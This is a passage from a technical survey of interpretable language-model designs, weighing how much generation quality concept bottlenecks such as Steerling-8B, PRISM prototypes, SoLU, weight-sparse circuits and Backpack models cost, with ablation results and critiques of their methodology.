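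All four improved with compute in both families. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also separates the effect of model size from that of training data. Larger models detect concepts more accurately and keep known and unknown concepts more distinct, and more data improves alignment. Separating size from data in the fits raised the share of variance they explain from 49–75% to 62–94%.

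As a result, for a fixed amount of training compute, a smaller model trained on more tokens has better-aligned concepts, while a larger model trained on fewer tokens separates its concepts better. The model size and token count that give the lowest loss fall between these two, so a designer who cares most about alignment or separation may have to accept a higher loss.

The forecasts for Steerling-8B were mixed:

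| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs reports that the independence loss turned out better than predicted. It was better than the forecast based on compute, but much worse than the forecast based on model size and data, which fits the small models better.

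The concept loss is hard to interpret at this precision. Chunks in a held-out sample had about 8 of the 33,732 concept labels each, so a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives better evidence, a concept detection AUC of 96.2%. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a case where a concept is present above one where it is absent.

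The trends across models did not hold within the longest run, Steerling-8B's pretraining. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell slightly, despite the additional data. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that masked too many tokens late in training and to the shift from correct labels to predicted concepts. Later training reduced the independence loss by 19%, but instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86, the highest among the finished models. How well the concepts stay separate thus depends on the training recipe as well as scale.

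### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the benchmarks and the average of all seven. HellaSwag tests common sense, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
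| Steerling-8B | 1 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points behind. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that benchmark, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek.

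The choice of training data accounts for much of this pattern. Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, and 44.4 after another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. Its MMLU score rose by 17 points in the same phase, partly because Madsen and colleagues abandoned the faulty masking schedule. The two changes together raised the model's average on their own set of tests by 10 points, more than the gap to the other models. Neither change had anything to do with making the model interpretable, and other mistakes of this kind may remain.

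The diffusion backbone also makes the comparison less clear, since five of the six other models are autoregressive. The exception, LLaDA, is a diffusion model of the same size that used about twice the compute and scores 10 points higher. The concept module could account for some of that difference, but the two models also differ in data, training schedule and how attention works between blocks.

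The differences are larger after instruction tuning. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6, compared with 27.9 for LLaMA2, 37.4 for DeepSeek, 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for LLaMA3. Instruction data differ even more between developers than pretraining data, so this result doesn't isolate the module's effect either. But it does show that the claim of competitive performance depends on which models are chosen for comparison.

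### Adding a bottleneck to a pretrained model

Starting from a trained black-box model avoids most of these problems, because the interpretable and ordinary versions share a backbone. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for both classifying and generating text.

For classification, they ask ChatGPT for concepts that typify each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset. A second model scores how similar each training text is to each concept. They then train the language model and a concept layer to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concepts. The baseline is RoBERTa, a language model of the same kind that they fine-tuned without concepts:

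| Dataset | Black box | Concepts, original scores | Concepts, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AGnews (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With the original scores, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. The correction almost eliminates this loss, but it uses the class label to set a concept's score to zero when the concept belongs to a different class from the text. For example, if a negative restaurant review praises the food, the correction still sets the score for "good food" to zero, because that concept belongs to positive reviews. The concepts then predict the class better partly because their scores contain information from the label, and their names may describe them less well.

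Sun and colleagues report that their models match standard black-box models at generation. This result applies to converting a model that has already learned to write, which should reduce quality less than learning through concepts from the start. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the method for being specific to one task and for relying on an external language model to supply the concepts. Steerling-8B's concept library covers general text and is about 70 times larger than the largest of the classification concept sets.

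### Prototypes instead of named concepts

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train interpretable models from scratch and compare them with matched baselines. Their architecture, PRISM, uses prototypes instead of named concepts. A prototype is a learned vector close to the hidden states of a group of similar training contexts. A person can understand it by looking at those contexts and the tokens it makes more likely.

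At each position $t$, the program measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state $z_t$ and every prototype $p_i$. It keeps the few most similar ones, with similarities $a_{t,i}$, and sets all other similarities and any negative values to zero. With $W$ as the output layer, the logits are

$$\ell_t = W r_t + \sum_i a_{t,i}\, W p_i, \qquad r_t = z_t - \sum_i a_{t,i}\, p_i .$$

Given the text "it can be fixed with a little ...", a model trained on children's stories assigns high probability to "help", "glue" and "patience". The sum shows how much each prototype adds to each word. As in Steerling-8B, the residual $r_t$ ensures that dividing the prediction this way doesn't change it.

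PRISM also has four losses. One rewards correct predictions, and another penalises a large residual. The third pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch of text, and the fourth pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. The fourth could reduce quality, because it pushes the backbone to group contexts that may need slightly different predictions.

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average benchmark accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matched black-box models, and sometimes higher. This measurement is more direct than any available for Steerling-8B, and it requires no concept labels. But the largest PRISM model is only a fifth of Steerling-8B's size, and small models score close to chance on some benchmarks, so a loss of 2.5 points can be a considerable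 part of their margin above chance.

PRISM's prototypes also differ from concepts chosen in advance, because a language model names them only after training, using the contexts and tokens associated with each one, as one would label the features of a black box. PRISM does build in a link from each prediction to a group of training examples, which makes tracing outputs to training data about 500 times faster than with methods for ordinary models that use the same memory. Comparing PRISM with its matched baselines therefore shows how much organising a model around its training examples reduces generation quality. The reduction may be smaller than it would be for a model organised around a vocabulary that people chose beforehand.

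## What do ablations of the structural modules reveal?

Comparing a matched pair of models shows how much generation quality is lost with an interpretable design overall, but not which part of the design is responsible. Researchers try to identify that part through ablations, in which they remove or replace one component and measure what changes. They use the word "ablation" for three different experiments, which can give different results even for the same component.

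### Three experiments with one name

One experiment retrains the model without the readable module to produce a matched baseline. The gap in quality between the two models is the total reduction caused by the module, including any harm its extra loss terms do to training. The paired language models with and without a concept module are an example.

Another experiment keeps the readable module and retrains the model without a residual channel or anything else that lets information bypass the readable parts. It measures how well the model can generate from the readable parts alone after it has had the chance to adapt to them. The loss in quality can be far larger, as it was for the concept-based GAN whose images became much worse without its unlabelled channel.

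The third experiment switches off a part of a trained model, usually by setting the part's output to zero or to its average value, without further training. This measures how much those particular weights depend on the part. The search for small circuits in sparse models uses this method.

Switching off part of a trained model can make that part look more important than it is. Suppose a model receives two copies of $x$, called $a$ and $b$, and has to predict $2x$. It may learn to predict $a + b$. Switching off $b$ then halves its prediction, but a model retrained without $b$ learns to predict $2a$ and makes no errors. Switching a part off can also make it look less important than it is, because a part can matter during training even if the finished model hardly uses it.

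### Removing Steerling-8B's residual

In Steerling-8B, the residual $\varepsilon$ equals the hidden state $h$ minus the sum of the known concepts $\hat k$ and unknown concepts $\hat u$, so the concept module by itself doesn't restrict what the model can express. Even a module of random concepts would leave every logit unchanged.

Madsen and colleagues retrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, so that its output layer received only $\hat k + \hat u$. They give the length of these training runs as 20 billion tokens in one place and 30 billion in another. The held-out loss stayed above the baseline's throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half its margin above chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, partly because they couldn't tell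 how the penalty would grow in larger models.

The residual seems to matter less in the finished 8-billion-parameter model. In its February 2026 announcement, Guide Labs reported that switching off the residual had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks, and took this as a sign that most of the predictive signal passes through concepts. Guide Labs also calls the residual a "small correction term" in the documentation it published with the model's code.

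The two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns a model that never had a residual and the other a model that learned with one. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- **Residual dropout.** The program that trained Steerling-8B dropped the residual at random, at a rate of 0.1 and then 0.3 for the last 150 billion tokens, so the model had already adapted to a weakened residual.
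- **Blocked gradients.** A gradient specifies how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The training program blocks the gradient of the language-modelling loss at the unknown concepts, so the network that produces $\hat u$ learns to copy what the known concepts miss, but not to predict text. With a residual, the backbone still receives the full training signal through $h$. Without one, much of that signal has to pass through the known concepts.
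- **Compressed unknown concepts.** The vectors for the unknown concepts come from a compressed table, which confines $\hat u$ to at most 256 dimensions. The hidden state of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304, so without a residual the known concepts have to supply everything in the other dimensions.
- **Substitution during training.** At least half the time, the program replaces $\hat u$ with its ideal value, which is whatever the correct concept labels leave out of $h$. If it also substitutes the correct labels for the known concepts, the two parts add up to exactly $h$. The model without a residual therefore probably still had an escape path for much of its training and lost it when it had to use its own predictions. In Steerling-8B's last training phase, the program stopped replacing $\hat u$ at once and phased out the correct labels gradually.

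The last three reasons suggest that the retraining experiment overstates how much a strict bottleneck hurts performance. A version with uncompressed unknown concepts and unblocked gradients might do better. That would fit the earlier results of Ismail and colleagues, whose module had no residual and barely changed benchmark accuracy. They do not mention compressing concept vectors or blocking gradients when they describe the module.

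The February result is even weaker evidence about a strict bottleneck. It covers benchmarks but not held-out loss, and a multiple-choice test can miss lost detail that doesn't change the ranking of the answers. It also doesn't show that the model could have learned equally well without the residual. One missing experiment is to switch off the residual in the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline, which would help explain why the two results differ. If the baseline's loss rose only slightly, the difference would come mainly from retraining, but if it rose a lot, model size or the length of training would be a better explanation.

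The share of the prediction that comes from concepts doesn't settle the matter either. Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution for a token $y$ as

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|} .$$

The formula uses absolute values, so it ignores cancellation. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 8, and the residual adds 2. The logit is 4, and half of it comes from the residual, but the formula gives a concept contribution of 18/20, or 90%. The residual could therefore matter a great deal for some tokens even though Steerling-8B's concept contribution averages 87.6%.

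Even a model without a residual would be only partly readable, because three quarters of its concepts have no names. Madsen and colleagues didn't train a version with only the known concepts, which would presumably do worse.

### Changes that affected only one side

Madsen and colleagues also tested six other choices in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each row of the table compares the alternative with the default. Alignment is again rated from 1 to 5.

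| Alternative | Effect on quality | Effect on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| No residual | Loss clearly higher, HellaSwag 31% instead of 36% | Contribution 1.0 by definition |
| Correct labels for known concepts phased out completely, not just to half the time | None | Alignment 2.6 instead of 3.7 |
| Uncompressed vectors for unknown concepts | None | Contribution 0.90 instead of 0.80 |
| Ideal values for unknown concepts phased out completely, not just to half the time | Loss slightly higher, HellaSwag lower | Contribution slightly higher |
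| Five unknown concepts per known one instead of three | None, or slightly worse | None |
| Blocks of 32 tokens instead of 64 | Loss higher | None |
| Uniform masking instead of increasingly heavy masking | Loss very slightly higher | None after an early difference |

Only two of the seven changes moved quality and interpretability in opposite directions. One was removing the residual, which lowered quality and, by definition, raised interpretability. The other had modest effects.

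Using the correct labels made the largest difference to interpretability and had no measurable effect on quality. The module's design suggests why. Only the language-modelling loss trains the known concepts' vectors, but changing one of them doesn't change the output as long as the three parts add up to $h$. The loss can therefore train these vectors only when something, such as residual dropout, stops the parts from doing so. Using correct labels at those moments trains the vector for "state elections" on passages about state elections, whereas using the model's own predictions trains it on whatever passages activate it, so its meaning may no longer match its name.

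The labels seem to matter mainly early in training. In Steerling-8B's last training phase, their use fell from half the time to zero, while alignment rose from 3.73 to 3.77.

Compressing the unknown concepts involves a different trade-off, between interpretability and computing resources. In Steerling-8B, a full table of these concepts would have 101,196 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 414 million parameters, while the compressed version has about 27 million. In the smaller test model, compression lowered the concept contribution by 0.1 on its 0-to-1 scale and left quality unchanged. A designer with enough memory for the full table could therefore have a somewhat more interpretable model of the same quality.

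A later ablation tested whether a model can learn to respond better to its concepts without losing other abilities. Steering Steerling-8B means adding a concept's vector to its hidden states, which was never done in pretraining. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the addition. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran the same 10-billion-token continuation of pretraining with and without four short phases of steering practice. The average score on five benchmarks was 52.0% without the practice and 51.9% with it. For steered text, the practice raised another language model's rating of quality from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2, and its rating of the concept's presence from 1.21 to 1.24.

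### A heart-sound generator

An ablation of an audio model had similar results. *H-LDM* (Xu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a model that generates heart sound recordings from clinical descriptions, trained on 5,282 recordings from 1,568 children. A variational autoencoder first learns to compress the recordings into four groups of hidden variables: rhythm, the two normal heart sounds, murmurs and background noise. One loss penalises correlation between the groups, and another uses small classifiers to check that each group represents what it should. A diffusion model then generates new values for these variables.

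Xu and colleagues removed or replaced four components in turn. They measured quality with Fréchet Audio Distance, a version of FID that uses audio features. The condition score measures how well the sound matches the clinical description, and the disentanglement score how independent the four groups are.

| Version | Audio distance (lower is better) | Condition score | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
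| Full model | 9.7 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary attention instead of attention adapted to the heartbeat | 12.1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| No coarse-to-fine generation | 15.5 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| No separate groups of hidden variables | 10.1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| No separate noise prediction for each group | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Removing the separate groups halved the disentanglement score but worsened the audio distance by only 4%. So the groups did not visibly reduce quality, and may have improved it slightly. By contrast, removing coarse-to-fine generation worsened the audio distance by 60% but lowered disentanglement by only 0.07.

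Xu and colleagues conclude that quality and interpretability can be optimised independently, and call the evidence decisive, but I think it is weaker. They designed the disentanglement score themselves, and it measures nearly the same thing as the loss they removed, so removing that loss was almost bound to lower the score. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs, which makes the difference between 9.7 and 10.1 hard to interpret.

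The condition score was almost unchanged, so a clinician could apparently still get the requested kind of heart sound from a written description without the separate groups. The groups might add the ability to change a murmur while keeping the rhythm the same. Xu and colleagues have a measure for this kind of control, but the ablation doesn't include it. Five cardiologists also assessed the model's recordings, but the ablation includes no such ratings for the reduced versions.

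### SoLU and its hidden features

An earlier experiment showed how an escape path can go unnoticed. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network spreads each feature across several neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. If the hypothesis is right, forcing each neuron to represent one thing should make the network worse.

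Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested an activation function designed to make neurons compete. An activation function turns the inputs of a layer's neurons into their outputs. Theirs, called SoLU, multiplies each input by its share in a softmax:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four neurons shrinks, for example from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors representing each feature in its own neuron.

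SoLU made neurons much easier to understand, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the larger models suffered more. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after SoLU. This operation subtracts the mean of the outputs and divides them by their standard deviation. It restored the lost quality:

| Version | Size of an ordinary model with equal loss | Neurons that people could interpret, 16-layer model |
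|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation function | 1 | about 35% |
| Ordinary activation function with extra normalisation | not reported | about halfway between 35% and 60% |
| SoLU alone | 0.5 to 0.7 | not measured formally |
| SoLU with extra normalisation | 0.95 to 1.05 | about 60% |

To compare quality, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, ranging from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, that differed only in the activation function and the extra normalisation. In most pairs, the losses differed by no more than about 0.01 nats.

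To measure interpretability, members of the research team looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The control version, which had only the extra normalisation, suggests that about half of the improvement in the 16-layer model didn't come from SoLU. The benefit also shrank in the largest model, where raters could interpret 42% of the neurons with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 neurons from each version, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

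The extra normalisation had restored more than quality. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor, so it makes no difference that SoLU has shrunk a signal. In particular, the sum in SoLU's denominator has no effect on the rest of the network:

$$\text{LN}\big(\text{SoLU}(x)\big) = \text{LN}\big(x \, e^{x}\big),$$

where LN stands for layer normalisation. The denominator does reduce the values that people inspect, because they look at the neurons before normalisation. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore appear negligible to a person and still have a large effect on the output.

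Elhage and colleagues looked for such hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalisation. Among the weak activations, examples that didn't fit this interpretation were much more common after normalisation. The test was informal, and the sorter knew which examples were which, but the result is what one would expect if spread-out features were passing through. They later lost confidence in their main measure of interpretability, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

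SoLU's extra normalisation therefore has a similar role to Steerling-8B's residual. Both let a model keep information that doesn't fit the readable structure, and quality drops when the model is trained without them. However, Steerling-8B's residual is a separate, measurable term, while the features hidden by SoLU look like unimportant activity in readable neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that training may still favour compressing information when only part of a network is constrained, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse.

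### Controls for a sound ablation

Removing a module often removes parameters and computation too, so a drop in quality may only reflect the model's smaller size. A fair comparison restores them elsewhere, for instance by enlarging the backbone. The versions also need comparable tuning. Elhage and colleagues used settings that earlier work had chosen for the ordinary model, which if anything put SoLU at a disadvantage. In Steerling's test of compressed concepts, the uncompressed version didn't predict text better even though it had about 207 million more parameters, so the imbalance strengthens the conclusion that compression doesn't hurt quality.

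Training runs also differ by chance, because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Suppose the loss typically varies by 0.01 nats between runs of the same model. If researchers train each version $n$ times, the standard error of the difference between their average losses is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{2/n} .$$

With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 nats, so a real difference of 0.01 nats would be indistinguishable from noise. It would take eight runs of each version to make that difference twice its standard error. Neither Madsen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report repeated runs for their ablations. This matters little for large effects, such as the fall in alignment from 3.7 to 2.6, but findings of "no effect" could hide small negative effects.

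Ablation studies need to measure both quality and interpretability in every version of the model. If Madsen and colleagues had looked only at loss and benchmarks, phasing out the correct labels would have seemed harmless. The interpretability measure must also be able to rise or fall, unlike concept contribution in a model with no residual. Blind human ratings are better in this respect, as long as raters see weak activations as well as strong ones.

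A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, increasingly heavy masking did very slightly better than uniform masking, so Madsen and colleagues used it for Steerling-8B. During that much longer run, the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell about a quarter from its peak as the masking grew heavier. They then compared the two schedules again by continuing to train the full-size model for 10 billion tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with uniform masking and fell to 28.0% with heavy masking.

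## How much capability do sparse, readable weights cost?

SoLU constrained only one part of each layer, and information got past the constraint in a form people could easily overlook. Weight-sparse training leaves less room for this because it constrains almost every connection in the network. But according to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar capability. Designs that constrain only part of the network need much less computation, but they leave more of the network unreadable.

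### Removing almost every connection

In an ordinary, or dense, network, a neuron takes input from every number, or channel, in the hidden state. A full explanation of the neuron has to cover all of these connections, and there can be thousands. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes a sparse alternative with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

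Limiting the number of connections also changes what the network learns. A neuron needs ten connections to read a concept spread over ten channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel. The limit therefore creates pressure to represent each concept in a single channel.

After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The main exception to this sparsity is a dense table with a score for every pair of successive tokens. The table lowers the loss and is easy to read because it records only which token tends to follow which.

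The models are small. Most have 8 layers, a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and a context of 256 tokens. They were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

### Counting the connections in a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

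For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that can do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or the places where a layer reads from or writes to a channel, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. Every node $i$ has a mask $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0, and the program replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i ,$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the node's average over the training data. A node with a mask of 0 still produces a number, but the number no longer depends on the input. The program learns the masks by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps, while the model's weights stay fixed. A mask can't change gradually from 1 to 0, so the program calculates its gradients as if the jump were a smooth curve.

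The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of 86% for the correct token. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks, which keeps a single large circuit from dominating the score. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

### How a sparse model closes a string

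The circuit for closing a Python string, described in the first section, uses one signal that detects an opening quotation mark and another that classifies it as double or single. An attention head compares a query from the last token with a key from each earlier token. The key is the detector signal and the query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier signal from there.

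If the product of query and key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens, the quotation mark receives $e^5/(e^5+9) \approx 0.94$ of the attention. If the classifier value is −1 for a single quotation mark and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs −0.94, which makes a closing single quotation mark more likely.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 edges in the whole model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find it without starting from a task. They are less hopeful about harder tasks. The main channels in the circuit for nested lists have 283 edges, and the parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They could only partly explain the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

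Even so, the list circuit led to a correct prediction. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

### What the sparsity buys

The sparse model's circuits, about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal loss, were also necessary for their tasks. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues also varied the training setup to find out what moves the frontier, the set of models for which neither loss nor circuit size can improve without the other getting worse:

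| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row shows a way to improve both quality and interpretability. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them, so it can express more while each neuron has fewer connections. The third row is less encouraging because more data is the usual way to improve a language model of a given size.

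Circuit size also measures only one kind of readability. Gao and colleagues tested how well circuits still worked when every node could take only two values, which would make each node easy to describe as on or off. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is a replication that uses children's stories instead of code. Drori found smaller circuits in the sparse models than in the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also doubts that the pruned circuits always match what the complete model does.

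Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of pruned circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% of those in Drori's passed reliably. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse weights are thus easier to explain one at a time, but most still have no explanation, and these rules describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes.

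### Why sparse models are so expensive

Setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero saves little computing time in practice, though a program could in principle skip almost all the multiplications. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the remaining weights are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense matrix multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered weights. During training, the program also has to compute an update for every weight to determine which ones to keep. Many neurons stop activating during training, which wastes part of the network.

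Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the penalty but not remove it. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, so it would have less room for arithmetic than a chip designed for dense networks.

A rough calculation translates the compute penalty into lost quality. In the ordinary autoregressive models of Madsen and colleagues, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.060. If the same relationship held here, a sparse model's loss would be $100^{0.06} \approx 1.32$ to $1{,}000^{0.06} \approx 1.51$ times that of a dense model trained with the same compute. For a dense model with a loss of 2 nats, the difference would be 0.6 to 1.0 nats, which would roughly double or nearly triple perplexity. The exponent comes from different data and larger training runs, so only the order of magnitude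 is meaningful. The same method gave a loss increase of just 0.2% for the compute that Steerling-8B's concept module uses.

Size is a separate obstacle, because Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They report the same limit in the version published at a 2026 conference. Adding nonzero weights makes circuits larger unless the total number of weights grows too, and that total soon becomes enormous. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the same limit and need for extra compute. The sparse models that other researchers trained in 2026 are small models for simple stories, so nobody seems to have shown that the method works at a larger scale.

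### Bridges to dense models

One way round the cost is to use a dense model for the actual work and a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention or neuron block, a bridge translates between the two. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and its decoder turns them back. The training loss is

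$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{translate}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dense}\to\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}\to\text{dense}} .$$

The first term rewards the sparse model for predicting text, and the second rewards accurate translation in both directions. To compute the last two, the program runs one model up to some block, translates its activations and runs the rest of the other model on them. The result should match the dense model's own predictions. Without these terms, the sparse model might compute the same answers in a different way.

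Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the quote classifier in the sparse model to the value for a single mark, and translated that change back to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that helps predict whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect.

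The dense model loses no quality because its weights don't change. But the method is post-hoc interpretation, so the explanation can be no more accurate than the translation. The method also requires training a sparse model, which still takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute by covering only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

Training a sparse model may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 neurons in an ordinary language model are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also looks for circuits in existing dense models. If such methods work for more complex behaviour, the gain from sparse training will be smaller than a comparison with older pruning methods suggests.

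### Backpacks: readable words, unreadable weights

An earlier design left the network dense and restricted only how words could influence the prediction. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word 16 fixed vectors, called senses. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction", another "replication" and another "religion". The vector that predicts the next word after position $i$ is a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far:

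$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell ,$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word $x_j$, and a transformer computes the weights $\alpha$ from the whole text. A sense promotes the same words wherever it appears, only more or less strongly. People can therefore edit it once and change the model's behaviour everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues edited the senses of "MacBook" so that the model associated it with HP instead of Apple, and weakened a sense of "CEO" that made "he" more likely than "she".

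They compared each Backpack with a transformer of the same size as the one that computes its weights. The senses are extra:

| Parameters, transformer | Parameters, Backpack | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Backpack | Grammar test, transformer | Grammar test, Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 40 million | 34.4 | 31.5 | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| 70 million | 100 million | 24.5 | 23.5 | 80.4% | 76.2% |
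| 124 million | 170 million | 20.2 | 20.1 | 81.9% | 76.3% |

The largest Backpack matches its comparison transformer's perplexity but has 37% more parameters. Extrapolating from the two larger transformers gives a perplexity of about 18 for a transformer with 170 million parameters, so at equal size the Backpack would be roughly 0.1 nats worse. As the models grow, the Backpack's advantage in perplexity shrinks from 8% to almost nothing, and its deficit on grammar more than doubles. However, the largest Backpack predicted words that depend on distant context more accurately than the transformer did (37.5% compared with 34.9%).

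Giving a Backpack more senses per word improves its predictions but leaves more vectors to read. In shorter training runs, a medium-sized Backpack had a perplexity of 38.6 with one sense per word, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. The senses explain only what each word contributes. They don't explain why one sense is weighted more than another, because the weights $\alpha$ come from a black box with 124 million parameters.

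### Sparse activations

Another option is to keep all the weights and let only a few neurons respond at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 models with five layers on children's stories. They varied the number of neurons in each layer, $256M$, and the number $K$ that could be active for each token. The loss approximately followed

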